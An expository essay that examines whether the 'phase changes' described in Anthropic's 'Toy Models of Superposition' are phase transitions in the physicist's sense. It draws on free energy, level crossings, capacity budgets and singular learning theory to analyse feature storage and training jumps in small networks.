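# The phase-transition analogy in Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition"

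## What is a phase transition, and what did the toy model take from physics?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the number of dimensions the network has for storing what it detects. Interpretability researchers, who try to read these lists, use the word "feature" for a property the network detects, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a dog in a sentence. Large networks appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, showed how this can happen in very small networks. The researchers trained the networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, and found that a network can represent several features as overlapping directions in the same few dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition helps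 only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

Whether and how the network stores a feature changes rather abruptly with the data. In one example, the network has two dimensions for five features. If all five are active on every input, training gives the two most important features a dimension each and leaves out the other three. If each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the network stores four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent from 90%, it stores all five. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls these shifts between ways of storing a feature "phase changes", maps them in a "phase diagram", and describes some of them as "first-order".

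The terms "phase" and "phase transition" come from physics, where they have exact meanings. A standard argument in physics rules out phase transitions in small systems, and the network behind the paper's first phase diagram is very small, with two inputs and one hidden dimension. Whether "phase" is more than a metaphor here depends on which part of the physics one has in mind.

### Water, magnets and free energy

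At atmospheric pressure, water is a liquid below 100°C and a gas above it. Iron is magnetic below 770°C and loses its magnetism above it. Martin, Monasson and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*, use both examples to introduce the vocabulary of phase transitions. In both, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity set from outside the system. Pressure or an external magnetic field can also be a control parameter. An order parameter is a quantity whose value indicates which phase the system is in. For water it is density, and for iron it is magnetisation, the degree to which iron's atomic magnets line up.

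When water boils, its density jumps, and liquid and vapour can coexist at the boiling point, which makes the transition first-order. As iron warms to 770°C, its magnetisation shrinks to zero without a jump, and two phases don't coexist at that temperature. Physicists call this a continuous or second-order transition. The kind of transition can depend on the details of the system. *Topological defects in out-of-equilibrium systems* (2026) notes that in the Potts model, an idealised magnet whose parts each take one of q states, the transition on a flat grid is continuous for q up to four and first-order for any larger q.

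One probability rule covers both kinds. A system at temperature T is in configuration C, a full specification of all its parts, with probability proportional to exp(−E(C)/T), where E is the energy. The sum of these exponentials over all configurations is the partition function Z, and it gives the free energy:

F = −T ln Z = (average energy) − T × (entropy)

Entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of configurations available to the system. The phase with the lowest free energy dominates. At low T, that is an orderly phase, because the energy term matters most. As T rises, the entropy term matters more, until a disordered phase has the lowest free energy because disorder allows many more configurations.

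Martin and colleagues work this out for a magnet made of N spins, arrows that can point only up (+1) or down (−1), with every spin coupled to every other. For large N the free energy per spin at magnetisation M, in an external field B, is

f(M) = −M²/2 − BM − T·s(M)

where s(M) is the entropy per spin of the arrangements that have that magnetisation. Without a field, the curve has a single valley at M = 0 as long as T is above 1. Below that the valley splits into two, at +M* and −M*, and M* grows from zero like √(3(1−T)), with no jump. That is the continuous transition. Now keep T below 1 and turn the field from slightly negative to slightly positive. The valley on the negative side was the deeper one, the valley on the positive side takes over, and the magnetisation jumps across. So the same magnet also has a first-order transition. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional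 machine learning* (2021) gives this swap as the general mechanism of the first-order kind: a local minimum of the free energy becomes the global one.

In *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, Hohm (2026) defines a first-order transition as a point where the free energy per part is continuous but has a corner, so its first derivative does not exist there. At a second-order transition, the first derivative exists but the second does not.

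### Small systems, and the exception at zero temperature

A single spin in a field B has energy −B when it points up and +B when it points down. Its partition function is Z = exp(B/T) + exp(−B/T), its free energy is −T ln(2 cosh(B/T)), and its average magnetisation is tanh(B/T). At any positive temperature these functions are smooth, with no corners or jumps. The free energy stays smooth for any finite number of spins, because Z is still a finite sum of exponentials, which is smooth and positive, and the logarithm of a smooth positive function is smooth. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) concludes that phase transitions "are solely a property of infinite systems". A true singularity requires the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of parts goes to infinity.

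A finite bucket of water still freezes. Hohm answers that a bucket holds about 10²⁵ molecules, so the change is strictly smooth but steep enough to be a jump for all practical purposes. Taking the infinite limit is a way to find where that happens.

But the smoothness argument assumes a positive temperature. As T falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the lowest-energy configuration, the ground state, and the free energy approaches the energy of that state. For the single spin this is −|B|, which has a corner at B = 0. At T = 0.1, the magnetisation climbs from −0.76 to +0.76 as the field goes from −0.1 to +0.1. At T = 0.01 the same climb takes a tenth of that range, and at T = 0 the magnetisation jumps from −1 to +1 at B = 0. A single spin can do this because the energies of its two configurations, though smooth functions of B, are straight lines that cross. A system that is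 always in the lower-energy configuration must switch configurations at this point, which is called a level crossing.

Quantum physicists deal with such crossings routinely. At zero temperature the free energy equals the ground-state energy, so its first derivative jumps where two levels cross, and *Bounding first-order quantum phase transitions in adiabatic quantum computing* (2023) counts the crossing as a first-order transition. According to *Quantum phase transitions*, a first-order quantum transition can occur in a system of finite size, whereas a continuous one becomes sharp only in the thermodynamic limit. Both works use "phase transition" more widely than the thermal definition allows. However, *Scaling behaviors at quantum and classical first-order transitions* (2023) points out that in a finite quantum system the levels avoid each other unless some conservation law lets them cross.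 This obstacle does not arise for a neural network minimising a loss, where the only question is which of two loss values is smaller.

### The toy model and its trade-off

The network of Elhage and colleagues receives n features, x₁ to xₙ. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses them into a smaller number m of hidden values, and the same matrix, transposed, expands these again:

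h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable constants, the biases, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The output should reproduce the input, and the loss measures how badly it fails:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. The bias lets the network output the average value of any feature it does not store, and a slightly negative bias removes small errors.

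To see what training has to balance, the paper first removes the ReLU. Adapting earlier work on linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, it writes the loss of this linear version as

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, an effect the paper calls feature benefit. The second sum is interference, the error that arises when one feature's activity alters the reading of another. Interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions allow at most m perpendicular directions.

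In a linear network the second force always wins. The smallest case shows why. Let two features with importances 1 and I, where I is below 1, share one dimension, and let u and v be the squares of their two weights. The formula then reduces to

L = 1 + I − (2 − u − v)(u + Iv)

For any fixed total u + v below 2, the loss is lowest when the whole total goes to the more important feature. The best total is 1, which stores that feature perfectly and drops the other, for a loss of I. An antipodal pair (u = v = 1) has a loss of 1 + I, the same as storing nothing. If the two features are equally important, splitting the dimension between them can match the loss from dedicating it to one, but never lower it. Sparsity doesn't change this, because with the best biases it only multiplies the whole loss by a common factor. The linear network keeps its m most important features and drops the rest, whatever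 the data.

With the ReLU back in place, an antipodal pair works well for features that are rarely active together. Set the two weights to 1 and −1 and the biases to zero. The input (0.8, 0) gives the hidden value 0.8, which expands to (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU removes the negative entry to give the correct output. The input (0, 0.8) works the same way with the signs reversed. The output is wrong only when both features are active at once. For example, the input (0.8, 0.3) gives a hidden value of 0.5 and an output of (0.5, 0), which is wrong in both places. At a sparsity of 0.9, exactly one of the two features is active on 18% of inputs and both are active on 1%, so the output is nearly always correct. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that as two features sharing one dimension become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers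 nearly all of the variance of both, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### What corresponds to what

Whether a feature is best left out, paired or given its own dimension therefore depends on sparsity and importance, much as a magnet's state depends on the field around it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) uses the vocabulary of physics but doesn't give a full list of equivalents, so the list below is an interpretation.

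| Physics | Toy model |
|---|---|
| Configuration of all the parts | A setting of the weights and biases |
| Energy | Loss |
| Ground state | The weights with the lowest loss |
| Control parameters | Sparsity and relative importance |
| Order parameter | Feature norm or feature dimensionality |
| Phases | Feature ignored, in superposition, or with its own dimension |
| Temperature | None |
| Entropy | None |

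Pairing loss with energy is common practice. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, does so in a dictionary of terms from the two fields, but against "order parameter" the entry for artificial networks reads "no correspondence". The toy model is better placed than most networks in this respect, because its builders chose the features and can look each one up in the weights. The norm ‖Wᵢ‖ is near 1 for a stored feature and near 0 for an ignored one. It cannot tell a feature with its own dimension from a member of an antipodal pair, since both have norm 1. Feature dimensionality can:

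Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The denominator counts, in effect, how many features share the direction, so Dᵢ is 1 for a dedicated dimension and ½ in an antipodal pair. An ignored feature has 0.

The two empty rows matter more. Changing the sparsity S is like changing the field on a magnet, not its temperature, even though sparsity governs how random the inputs are. The loss averages over the inputs, so changing S reshapes the loss as a function of the weights, as a field reshapes the magnet's energy. A temperature would let the weights stray from their best setting, which neither axis of the original diagram does. The axes are the relative importance of the second feature and the density 1 − S. At every point, Elhage and colleagues looked for the best weights, both by training ten networks and discarding the one with the highest loss, and by comparing the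 calculated losses of a few candidate arrangements. Training does have noise from the random batches of data, and Pei mentions work that likens this to thermal noise, but the diagram does not vary it. The diagram therefore most resembles a zero-temperature phase diagram in physics, where each region has one ground state and the energies of two states cross at a border. This too is an interpretation, and Elhage and colleagues do not put it in these terms.

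Work on other networks supports this. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, show that the free energy becomes the lowest loss as the temperature goes to zero, and they classify transitions by which derivative of the lowest loss jumps. They study linear networks with a penalty on large weights, and vary the strength of the penalty. Networks with one hidden layer have a second-order transition and deeper ones have a first-order transition. Both occur at finite size, so Ziyin and Ueda also use "phase transition" in the wider sense. A loss with a single weight w shows that even a continuous transition doesn't require an infinite system. The lowest value of w⁴ + aw² is 0 when a is positive and −a²/4 when a is negative, so its second derivative with respect to a jumps at a = 0. In Ziyin and Ueda's scheme, the penalty plays the role of entropy. The toy model's loss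 has no penalty, so the entropy row of the table is empty. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, explicitly describe similar linear networks as systems at zero temperature, and trace their first-order transitions to level crossings of the loss.

Elhage and colleagues say they use "phase change" in the "generalized sense" of a discontinuous change, not in the technical sense of a discontinuity that arises in the limit of infinite system size. This is more cautious than necessary in one respect, because they call the change "first-order" based on a corner in the lowest loss where the losses of two arrangements cross, and at zero temperature that criterion requires no infinite limit. However, Martin and colleagues describe a phase transition as the onset of collective behaviour in a system of many elements, and two features in one dimension show little collective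 behaviour. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) train the same kind of network with 10,000 features. They return to the stricter usage and say that a sharp transition requires a limit of large size.

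## Does the two-feature phase diagram show a real phase transition?

Elhage and colleagues used two features and one hidden dimension for their first phase diagram because many features change at once in larger networks, which makes it hard to isolate what happens to one "extra" feature. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1. The diagram's axes are the second feature's importance I, from 0.1 to 10, and the density p = 1 − S of both features, from 1.0 down to 0.01. Each point averages the best nine of ten trained networks.

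The network ignores the second feature, stores it in an antipodal pair with the first, or gives it the whole dimension and ignores the first. Each of these three outcomes fills a region of the diagram. The borders between regions look sharp, except for a blurred patch around the triple point, where all three meet.

### Three candidate solutions

Elhage and colleagues picked one natural setting of the weights for each of the states [1, 0], [1, −1] and [0, 1], and calculated which has the lowest loss at each point of the phase diagram. They then compared the result with the trained networks.

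The losses are easy to calculate without the biases. The square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so a network that always outputs zero for the second feature has a loss of Ip/3. A network that ignores the first feature instead has a loss of p/3. The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, which has probability p². Both errors then equal the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

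| Weights | Second feature | Loss | At I = 0.5, p = 0.8 | At I = 0.5, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | Ignored | Ip/3 | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| [1, −1] | In an antipodal pair | (1 + I)p²/6 | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| [0, 1] | Has its own dimension | p/3 | 0.267 | 0.167 |

The loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to the density p, and the loss from storing both features as a pair is proportional to p², so the pair has the lower loss once the features are sparse enough. If the second feature is less important than the first, the pair is better below p = 2I/(1 + I), which is 2/3 at I = 0.5. Both settings have a loss of 1/9 at that border, but as the density rises past it, the slope of the lowest loss drops from 1/3 to 1/6 and the second feature's weight jumps from −1 to 0. The paper calls the change "first-order" because of this sudden change in slope.

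However, comparing three fixed weight settings produces corners whether or not the network itself would jump, because the minimum of a few smooth curves has a corner wherever the two lowest cross at different slopes. A real network can take any weights, so it might move gradually from [1, 0] to [1, −1] through intermediate settings, each the best at its own density, without a jump.

At I = 0.5 and p = 2/3, the two candidates tie at a loss of 0.111, while the weights [1, −½], which lie between them, have a loss of 0.116. The loss therefore rises slightly along the direct path between the candidates, as one expects of a first-order transition. This result covers only the direct path, and checking the others requires the loss at every possible pair of weights.

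### The exact loss

In a comment published with "Toy Models of Superposition," Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the loss minima for the model without biases. Many of them resemble one of the three candidate solutions, but the weights can differ noticeably from 0 and ±1. Between two of the cases he plotted, the minimum moves continuously through weight space as sparsity changes, which McGrath takes to explain the blur around the triple point.

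McGrath also found a state missing from the list, which he calls the "confused feature" regime. When features are dense and both important, the best weights are both about 0.71, with the same sign, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. The change from this state to the antipodal pair appears discontinuous. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised such a solution could occur without correlated features.

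In the conference talk *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) located that jump for two equally important features. At any sparsity S strictly between 0 and 1, the loss has two kinds of minimum. One is the same-sign solution, with a loss of p/3 − p²/4, where p = 1 − S is the density. The other is an antipodal pair with weights slightly longer than 1, whose squared length is (3 + 5S)/(2 + 6S). The two losses are equal at a density of 0.582 (a sparsity of 0.418), and the antipodal pair has the lower loss only below that density. As the density rises past this point, the slope of the lowest loss falls from about 0.36 to about 0.04. Gerraty calls this a first-order phase transition, again in the wider sense.

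The jump here can't come from comparing only a short list of candidate solutions, because the solutions on either side of it are both minima of the full loss. But comparing only the three candidates did produce the wrong diagram. With equal importance, the pair has the lowest loss of the three at every density below 1. Also, [1, 0] is not a minimum in this version of the network. Adding a little positive weight on the second feature always lowers the loss, because when both features are active, a small output for the second is better than none.

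Some of this depends on leaving out the biases, which the trained networks in the original experiment had. With a bias, the network can output the second feature's average value instead of zero, which lowers the loss from ignoring that feature from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). At I = 0.5, the border with the antipodal pair [1, −1] then moves from p = 2/3 to 4/9, or slightly higher because biases also help the pair a little. At equal importance, ignoring a feature now has exactly the same loss as the same-sign (confused-feature) solution, which has a clear advantage only without biases. The crossing with the antipodal pair remains with or without biases.

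McGrath's surfaces have two minima for some combinations of sparsity and importance. Near a transition, the better minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction, so far fewer starting points lead to it and training can end in the worse one. If some of the nine networks averaged in the trained diagram end in one minimum and some in the other, even a perfectly sharp border would look blurred.

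### Three features, and five

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, two with importance 1 and the third with importance I. They compared four candidate solutions, in which the network ignores the third feature, ignores one of the other two, pairs the third with one of the others, or pairs the other two and gives the third its own dimension. Without biases, the losses are Ip/3, p/3, (1 + I)p²/6 and p²/3, respectively.

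When I is below 1, the border between ignoring the third feature and pairing it is the same as before. When I is above 1, the third feature gets its own dimension at every density below 1, because the two less important features can share the other dimension. The third feature therefore jumps from half a dimension to a whole one at I = 1.

Elhage and colleagues did not consider a fifth arrangement, an equilateral triangle of all three features in the plane, although elsewhere they call it the optimal strategy for three equal features. With directions of length one, no biases, and equal importance, the triangle's loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8. This is higher than p²/3, so the triangle would not have had the lowest loss in this simplified setting. It might do better with biases and shorter weights, especially when features are dense.

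The paper's experiment with five features in two dimensions depends less on the choice of candidates. When all five features are equally important and have a density of 0.05, the network arranges them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature slightly activates its neighbours' outputs. The network cancels this with small negative biases and lengthens its weight vectors to compensate for the biases.

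Elhage and colleagues then changed how often one feature is active. The other four move away from it when it is active more often and closer when it is active less often, and the pentagon deforms smoothly. But once the feature is about 2.5 times sparser than the rest, the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs of the common features, and the network does not represent the rare one.

Training often gets stuck in the worse of the two shapes. Elhage and colleagues made use of this by fitting each network many times and plotting the failures along with the successes. The losses fall on two curves, one for each shape, and the curves cross where the collapse occurs. Nobody supplied the shapes in advance, so this is better evidence of a first-order change than the three-candidate calculation. The result also looks more like boiling water, which expands gradually as it warms before its density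 jumps. The remaining weakness is that a third shape with a lower loss could exist that training never found.

With more features, the region labelled "superposition" divides further. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, feature dimensionalities cluster at particular fractions as sparsity changes: ¾ for features arranged as a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle, ½ for an antipodal pair, ⅖ for a pentagon and ⅜ for a square antiprism, a solid with eight corners. The paper compares these arrangements to the many crystal forms of ice. The two-feature diagram has only one kind of superposition because no other kind fits in one dimension.

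### Capacity as a budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a general explanation of why some changes are jumps and others are smooth. The paper treats feature dimensionality, which it calls capacity, as a budget. Each feature can have a capacity between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

A feature's marginal benefit is the reduction in loss from giving it a little more capacity. If feature A has a higher marginal benefit than feature B, moving capacity from B to A lowers the total loss until their marginal benefits are equal or one feature reaches its limit. In the best allocation, all features with partial capacity therefore have the same marginal benefit. An ignored feature has a lower marginal benefit even at zero capacity, and a feature with a full dimension has a higher one even at a capacity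 of 1.

The effect of changing the features' relative importance depends on whether giving a feature more capacity has diminishing or increasing returns. If returns diminish, the two features share the capacity, and the split shifts smoothly as their importance changes. If returns increase, whichever feature is ahead should get all the capacity, so a small change in importance can flip the whole allocation.

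The division of a dimension between two features has the same structure as the magnet described earlier, with the features' relative importance playing the role of the field. With diminishing returns, the loss as a function of this division has one minimum, like the magnet's free energy at high temperature. With increasing returns, it has two minima, one at each end, where a single feature has the whole dimension.

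Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. Their network has a different task from Anthropic's. It has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. The coefficient vᵢ serves as the importance of feature i. For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

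The first sum is again the benefit of representing features, and the second is interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴, which measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values. It is 3 for a bell curve. For inputs that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly around zero, it is 1.8/p, so sparser features have higher kurtosis. A high k makes interference matter less relative to the benefit.

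When k is 3 or less, the best solution gives a full dimension to each of the most important features and ignores the others. Above 3, features can share dimensions.

In an example with six features and three dimensions, five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. At a kurtosis of 9, which corresponds to a density of 0.2, the sixth feature gets no capacity until V reaches 0.36. Its capacity then rises smoothly as 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3, passing ½ when all six features are equally important and reaching 1 at V = 1.82. At a kurtosis of 4, the capacity rises from 0 to 1 between V = 0.77 and V = 1.25. At a kurtosis of 3, the feature jumps from ignored to fully represented at V = 1.

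The diagram therefore has a line of first-order jumps at V = 1 that ends at k = 3, beyond which the change is continuous. Water has a similar line between liquid and vapour, which ends at a critical point at about 374°C and 218 atmospheres. Beyond that point, one turns into the other without a jump. Scherlis and colleagues call the resemblance "striking", and note that at their critical point every way of dividing the full capacity between the two features is equally good.

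They also list differences from a typical second-order transition. The marginal benefit, which they consider a better order parameter than capacity, has corners at both edges of the region where features share, but in a typical second-order transition it would vary smoothly there. They doubt that critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities grow or vanish near a critical point, have any meaningful counterpart here. An example of such an exponent is the ½ in the square-root growth of the magnet's magnetisation. In the quadratic model, capacity starts to rise linearly from the lower edge because the formula is smooth until it reaches zero and the budget rules out negative values.

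### Different networks, different diagrams

Before that paper came out, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported in a comment included in "Toy Models of Superposition" that his team had replicated the phase diagrams. He added that the diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function", the network's non-linear step, which was ReLU in the original.

In Redwood's own model, Scherlis and colleagues found the same general layout for three activation functions: squaring, ReLU and GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. In each case the change is sharp at mild sparsity and gradual at high sparsity. In Anthropic's model, by contrast, a feature's capacity stays close to ½ over a large region, presumably because features form antipodal pairs. Each pair fills one dimension, so a feature can gain capacity only if its partner loses the same amount. In Redwood's quadratic model, all the partly represented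 features overlap in one large group, and the group's capacity can be split among them in any proportion.

The number of dimensions also matters. With six features in three dimensions, Anthropic's model keeps a feature in superposition even when that feature is orders of magnitude more important than the others, but it does not do so with six features in five dimensions.

A diagram that changes with the activation function is compatible with the physics of phase transitions. Physicists value these transitions partly for their universality, meaning that near a continuous transition, systems as different as a fluid and a magnet can have the same critical exponents. But universality does not apply to the position of the borders. Water and alcohol boil at different temperatures, and as the Potts model shows, even the kind of transition can differ. First-order transitions generally lack the shared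 exponents. To find universality in these networks, someone would have to measure an exponent at a continuous transition and get the same value with different activation functions, and neither group reports such a measurement.

The variation limits how far the numbers apply to other networks. Elhage and colleagues call their choice of evenly spread feature values arbitrary, and it affects the result considerably. If an active feature always had the value 1, the bias-free border at I = 0.5 would lie at a density of 1/3 instead of 2/3.

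## Are the jumps during training phase transitions?

Each phase diagram covers two or three features. Elhage and colleagues also measured the average number of dimensions per stored feature in their networks with 400 features. This ratio falls as sparsity increases, but it has flat stretches at 1 and ½. At ½, the features stay in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsities.

Elhage and colleagues say the graph "very vaguely resembles" the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which a thin layer of electrons keeps the same electrical conductance over a range of magnetic fields, then moves to another value. These values are simple fractions of a fixed unit. Elhage and colleagues propose no common mechanism, so the resemblance is only in the shape of the graph.

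A comparison with the Thomson problem goes deeper. The problem is to place electric charges on a sphere so that their mutual repulsion has the lowest energy. Suppose that only one feature is active at a time, that all stored directions have length one, and that the biases are zero. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes it, the network then has to minimise

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Two directions add to this sum only if they are less than 90° apart, and they add more the closer they are. Minimizing the sum is the Thomson problem with a different law of repulsion.

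It also helps to explain the fractions at which features cluster. Five charges on a sphere form a triangle around the equator with one charge at each pole. The triangle and the poles lie in perpendicular spaces, so the three features in the triangle get ⅔ of a dimension each and the two at the poles get ½. The networks show no cluster at ⅗, the fraction each feature would get if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is peculiar to the toy model.

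### A jump in time

The fractions also appear during training. In one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality throughout. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places, and the loss dropped slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They call these "energy level" jumps, and suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps.

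The jumps during training differ from the ones in the phase diagram. Each point in the diagram stands for a different dataset, and the best weights change at a border. During a training run, the data and the loss function stay the same, so the best weights do too, and only the model's current weights move. A closer physical parallel is water that has cooled below 0°C without freezing and then suddenly turns to ice. Ice already had the lower free energy before the water froze, and the moment of freezing depends on the history of that sample.

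The loss can drop suddenly without two competing states. Saxe and colleagues, whose work on linear networks lies behind the toy model's loss formula, solved an example that Levine recounts. In it, a is the strength with which a linear network has learned one pattern in its data, and s is the strength it should reach. Training changes a at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ sets the time scale. If s is 1 and a starts at 0.001, a takes 3.5τ to get halfway to s, and the climb from 10% to 90% of s takes 2.2τ. If a starts at a millionth, the time to get halfway doubles to 6.9τ, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ.

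So the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop, even though there is only one solution and nothing has crossed a threshold. The plateau exists because training is slow near the stationary point a = 0. A plateau followed by a drop is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition.

### Pentagon, hexagon and sample size

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) looked for a control parameter that could explain the jumps, and chose the number of training examples, n. Their network has two hidden dimensions and six features, exactly one of which is active on each input. In this limit of extreme sparsity, they derived an exact formula for the loss and showed that regular polygons of feature directions are stationary points. A pentagon stores five features and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.06874, of which 0.0556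 comes from the ignored feature. A hexagon stores all six, with a loss of 0.04819.

The hexagon has the lower loss, but with little data it need not be the more probable solution. Chen and colleagues show this with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights give the same output. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and never trains a network at all. It starts from a prior, here a bell curve around zero for each weight and bias. After n examples, the probability of the weights w is proportional to

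prior(w) × exp(−nL(w))

and this updated distribution is the posterior. The second factor has the same form as exp(−E/T) in physics, with the loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. A small dataset corresponds to a high temperature, at which many settings remain probable.

The amount of room around each solution then matters as well as its loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures this room. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. For a single weight with loss w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing to λ.

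For these polygons, λ is half the number of directions in parameter space that affect the loss. The network has twelve weights and six biases, which give 18 directions. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ is 8.5. Rotating the pentagon also leaves the loss unchanged, as do small changes to the ignored feature's two weights and bias, so 14 directions remain and λ is 7.

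With n examples, the posterior separates losses that differ by about 1/n. The room around a solution therefore shrinks like n^−λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n. The free energy of the region around a solution is then approximately

F = nL + λ log n + c

with natural logarithms. This F is the physicist's free energy divided by the temperature. The constant c collects the smaller terms. Chen and colleagues include only the prior's contribution, which is half the sum of the squared weights and biases. It is larger for the hexagon, which has longer weight vectors and larger biases.

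| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| λ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant c | 3.62 | 6.38 |
| F at n = 300 | 64.2 | 69.3 |
| F at n = 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| F at n = 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 |

The pentagon has the lower free energy up to n = 601, and the hexagon does after that. Without the constants, the two free energies would cross at about n = 445. The pentagon's constant is only a lower bound, because the ignored feature's bias can take any negative value. Each unit of error in the difference between the constants moves the crossing by about 55 examples.

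To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, and sorted the results by the number of corners. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between n = 600 and n = 700, which appears to agree with the prediction. However, the probability model stated in their paper halves the squared error, while the calculation behind the prediction doesn't. Including the half would move the predicted crossing to around 1,300, so the prediction fits the samples only if the sampling also used the full squared error.

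The Bayesian version adds a temperature and something like an entropy, which the original toy model lacked. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits the free energy exactly into two parts: the average of n times the training loss, where n is the number of training samples, and a measure of how far the posterior has narrowed from the prior. Physicists who study learning also treat the number of samples as a control parameter. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning do this, and trace phase transitions to competition between energy and entropy.

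However, the system is still small, and the switch is gradual. The formula gives odds of ten to one for the pentagon at about n = 470 and ten to one for the hexagon at about n = 730. If the differences in L, λ and c were all a hundred times larger, as they might be in a much larger network, the crossing would stay at n = 601, but the same swing in the odds would take fewer than three examples. A true jump would again require the thermodynamic limit. Chen and colleagues use "phase transition" in its wider sense, for the finite version.

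### From sample size to training time

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. They started one set of runs from a slightly perturbed square and another 400 runs from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The loss curves had plateaus at the values of the known stationary points, and whenever the loss dropped to a lower plateau, the estimated λ rose. They call the two curves "opposing staircases". In one sequence, the network went from a square to the pentagon, and then to a pentagon with a small positive bias on the ignored feature, so that it outputs that feature's average value.

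Chen and colleagues made transitions more likely by starting from the square, so that training would pass high-loss stationary points. Even then, fewer than a third of 30 random seeds produced a transition. The estimates of λ were also rough. They were negative for some shapes, which is impossible for λ, although Chen and colleagues consider the ranking of the shapes correct.

From these runs they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior should also switch from the first to the second at some sample size. When the loss falls and the constants are equal, the free energies cross only if λ rises, so the hypothesis is largely a prediction that λ rises at each jump. For the move from the square to the pentagon, the formula with constants gives a crossing near n = 380. Two moves between variants of the square were inconclusive,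 because the crossings came at such small n that slight errors in λ or the constants could remove them.

The hypothesis allows for transitions in the posterior that never occur in training. With the 1,000 examples used in the training runs, the formula makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon, yet no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues point out that two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. A barrier can trap a training run, but the region the posterior favors depends only on how much probability each region holds.

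A more basic gap is that the sample size stayed at 1,000 throughout each run, so the theory's control parameter did not change while the jumps took place. The noise in SGD also acts as a temperature, which *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) gives as the learning rate divided by the batch size, but Chen and colleagues kept both fixed too. Their results show that training and Bayesian learning visit some of the same solutions in a similar order, but they don't establish what takes the place of a growing sample size during training.

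### Stages in transformers

For transformers, the networks behind current language models, nobody has a list of stationary points to compare with the plateaus. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimated λ throughout training and used the flat points of its curve to divide training into stages. This gave five stages for a language model with about 3 million parameters and five for a network with about 50,000 parameters that learned to solve regression problems.

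The language model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, and then learned common longer sequences. In the third and fourth stages it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the fifth stage. The other boundaries line up with separately measured changes, which suggests that λ tracks something real, and no one had to specify in advance what to look for.

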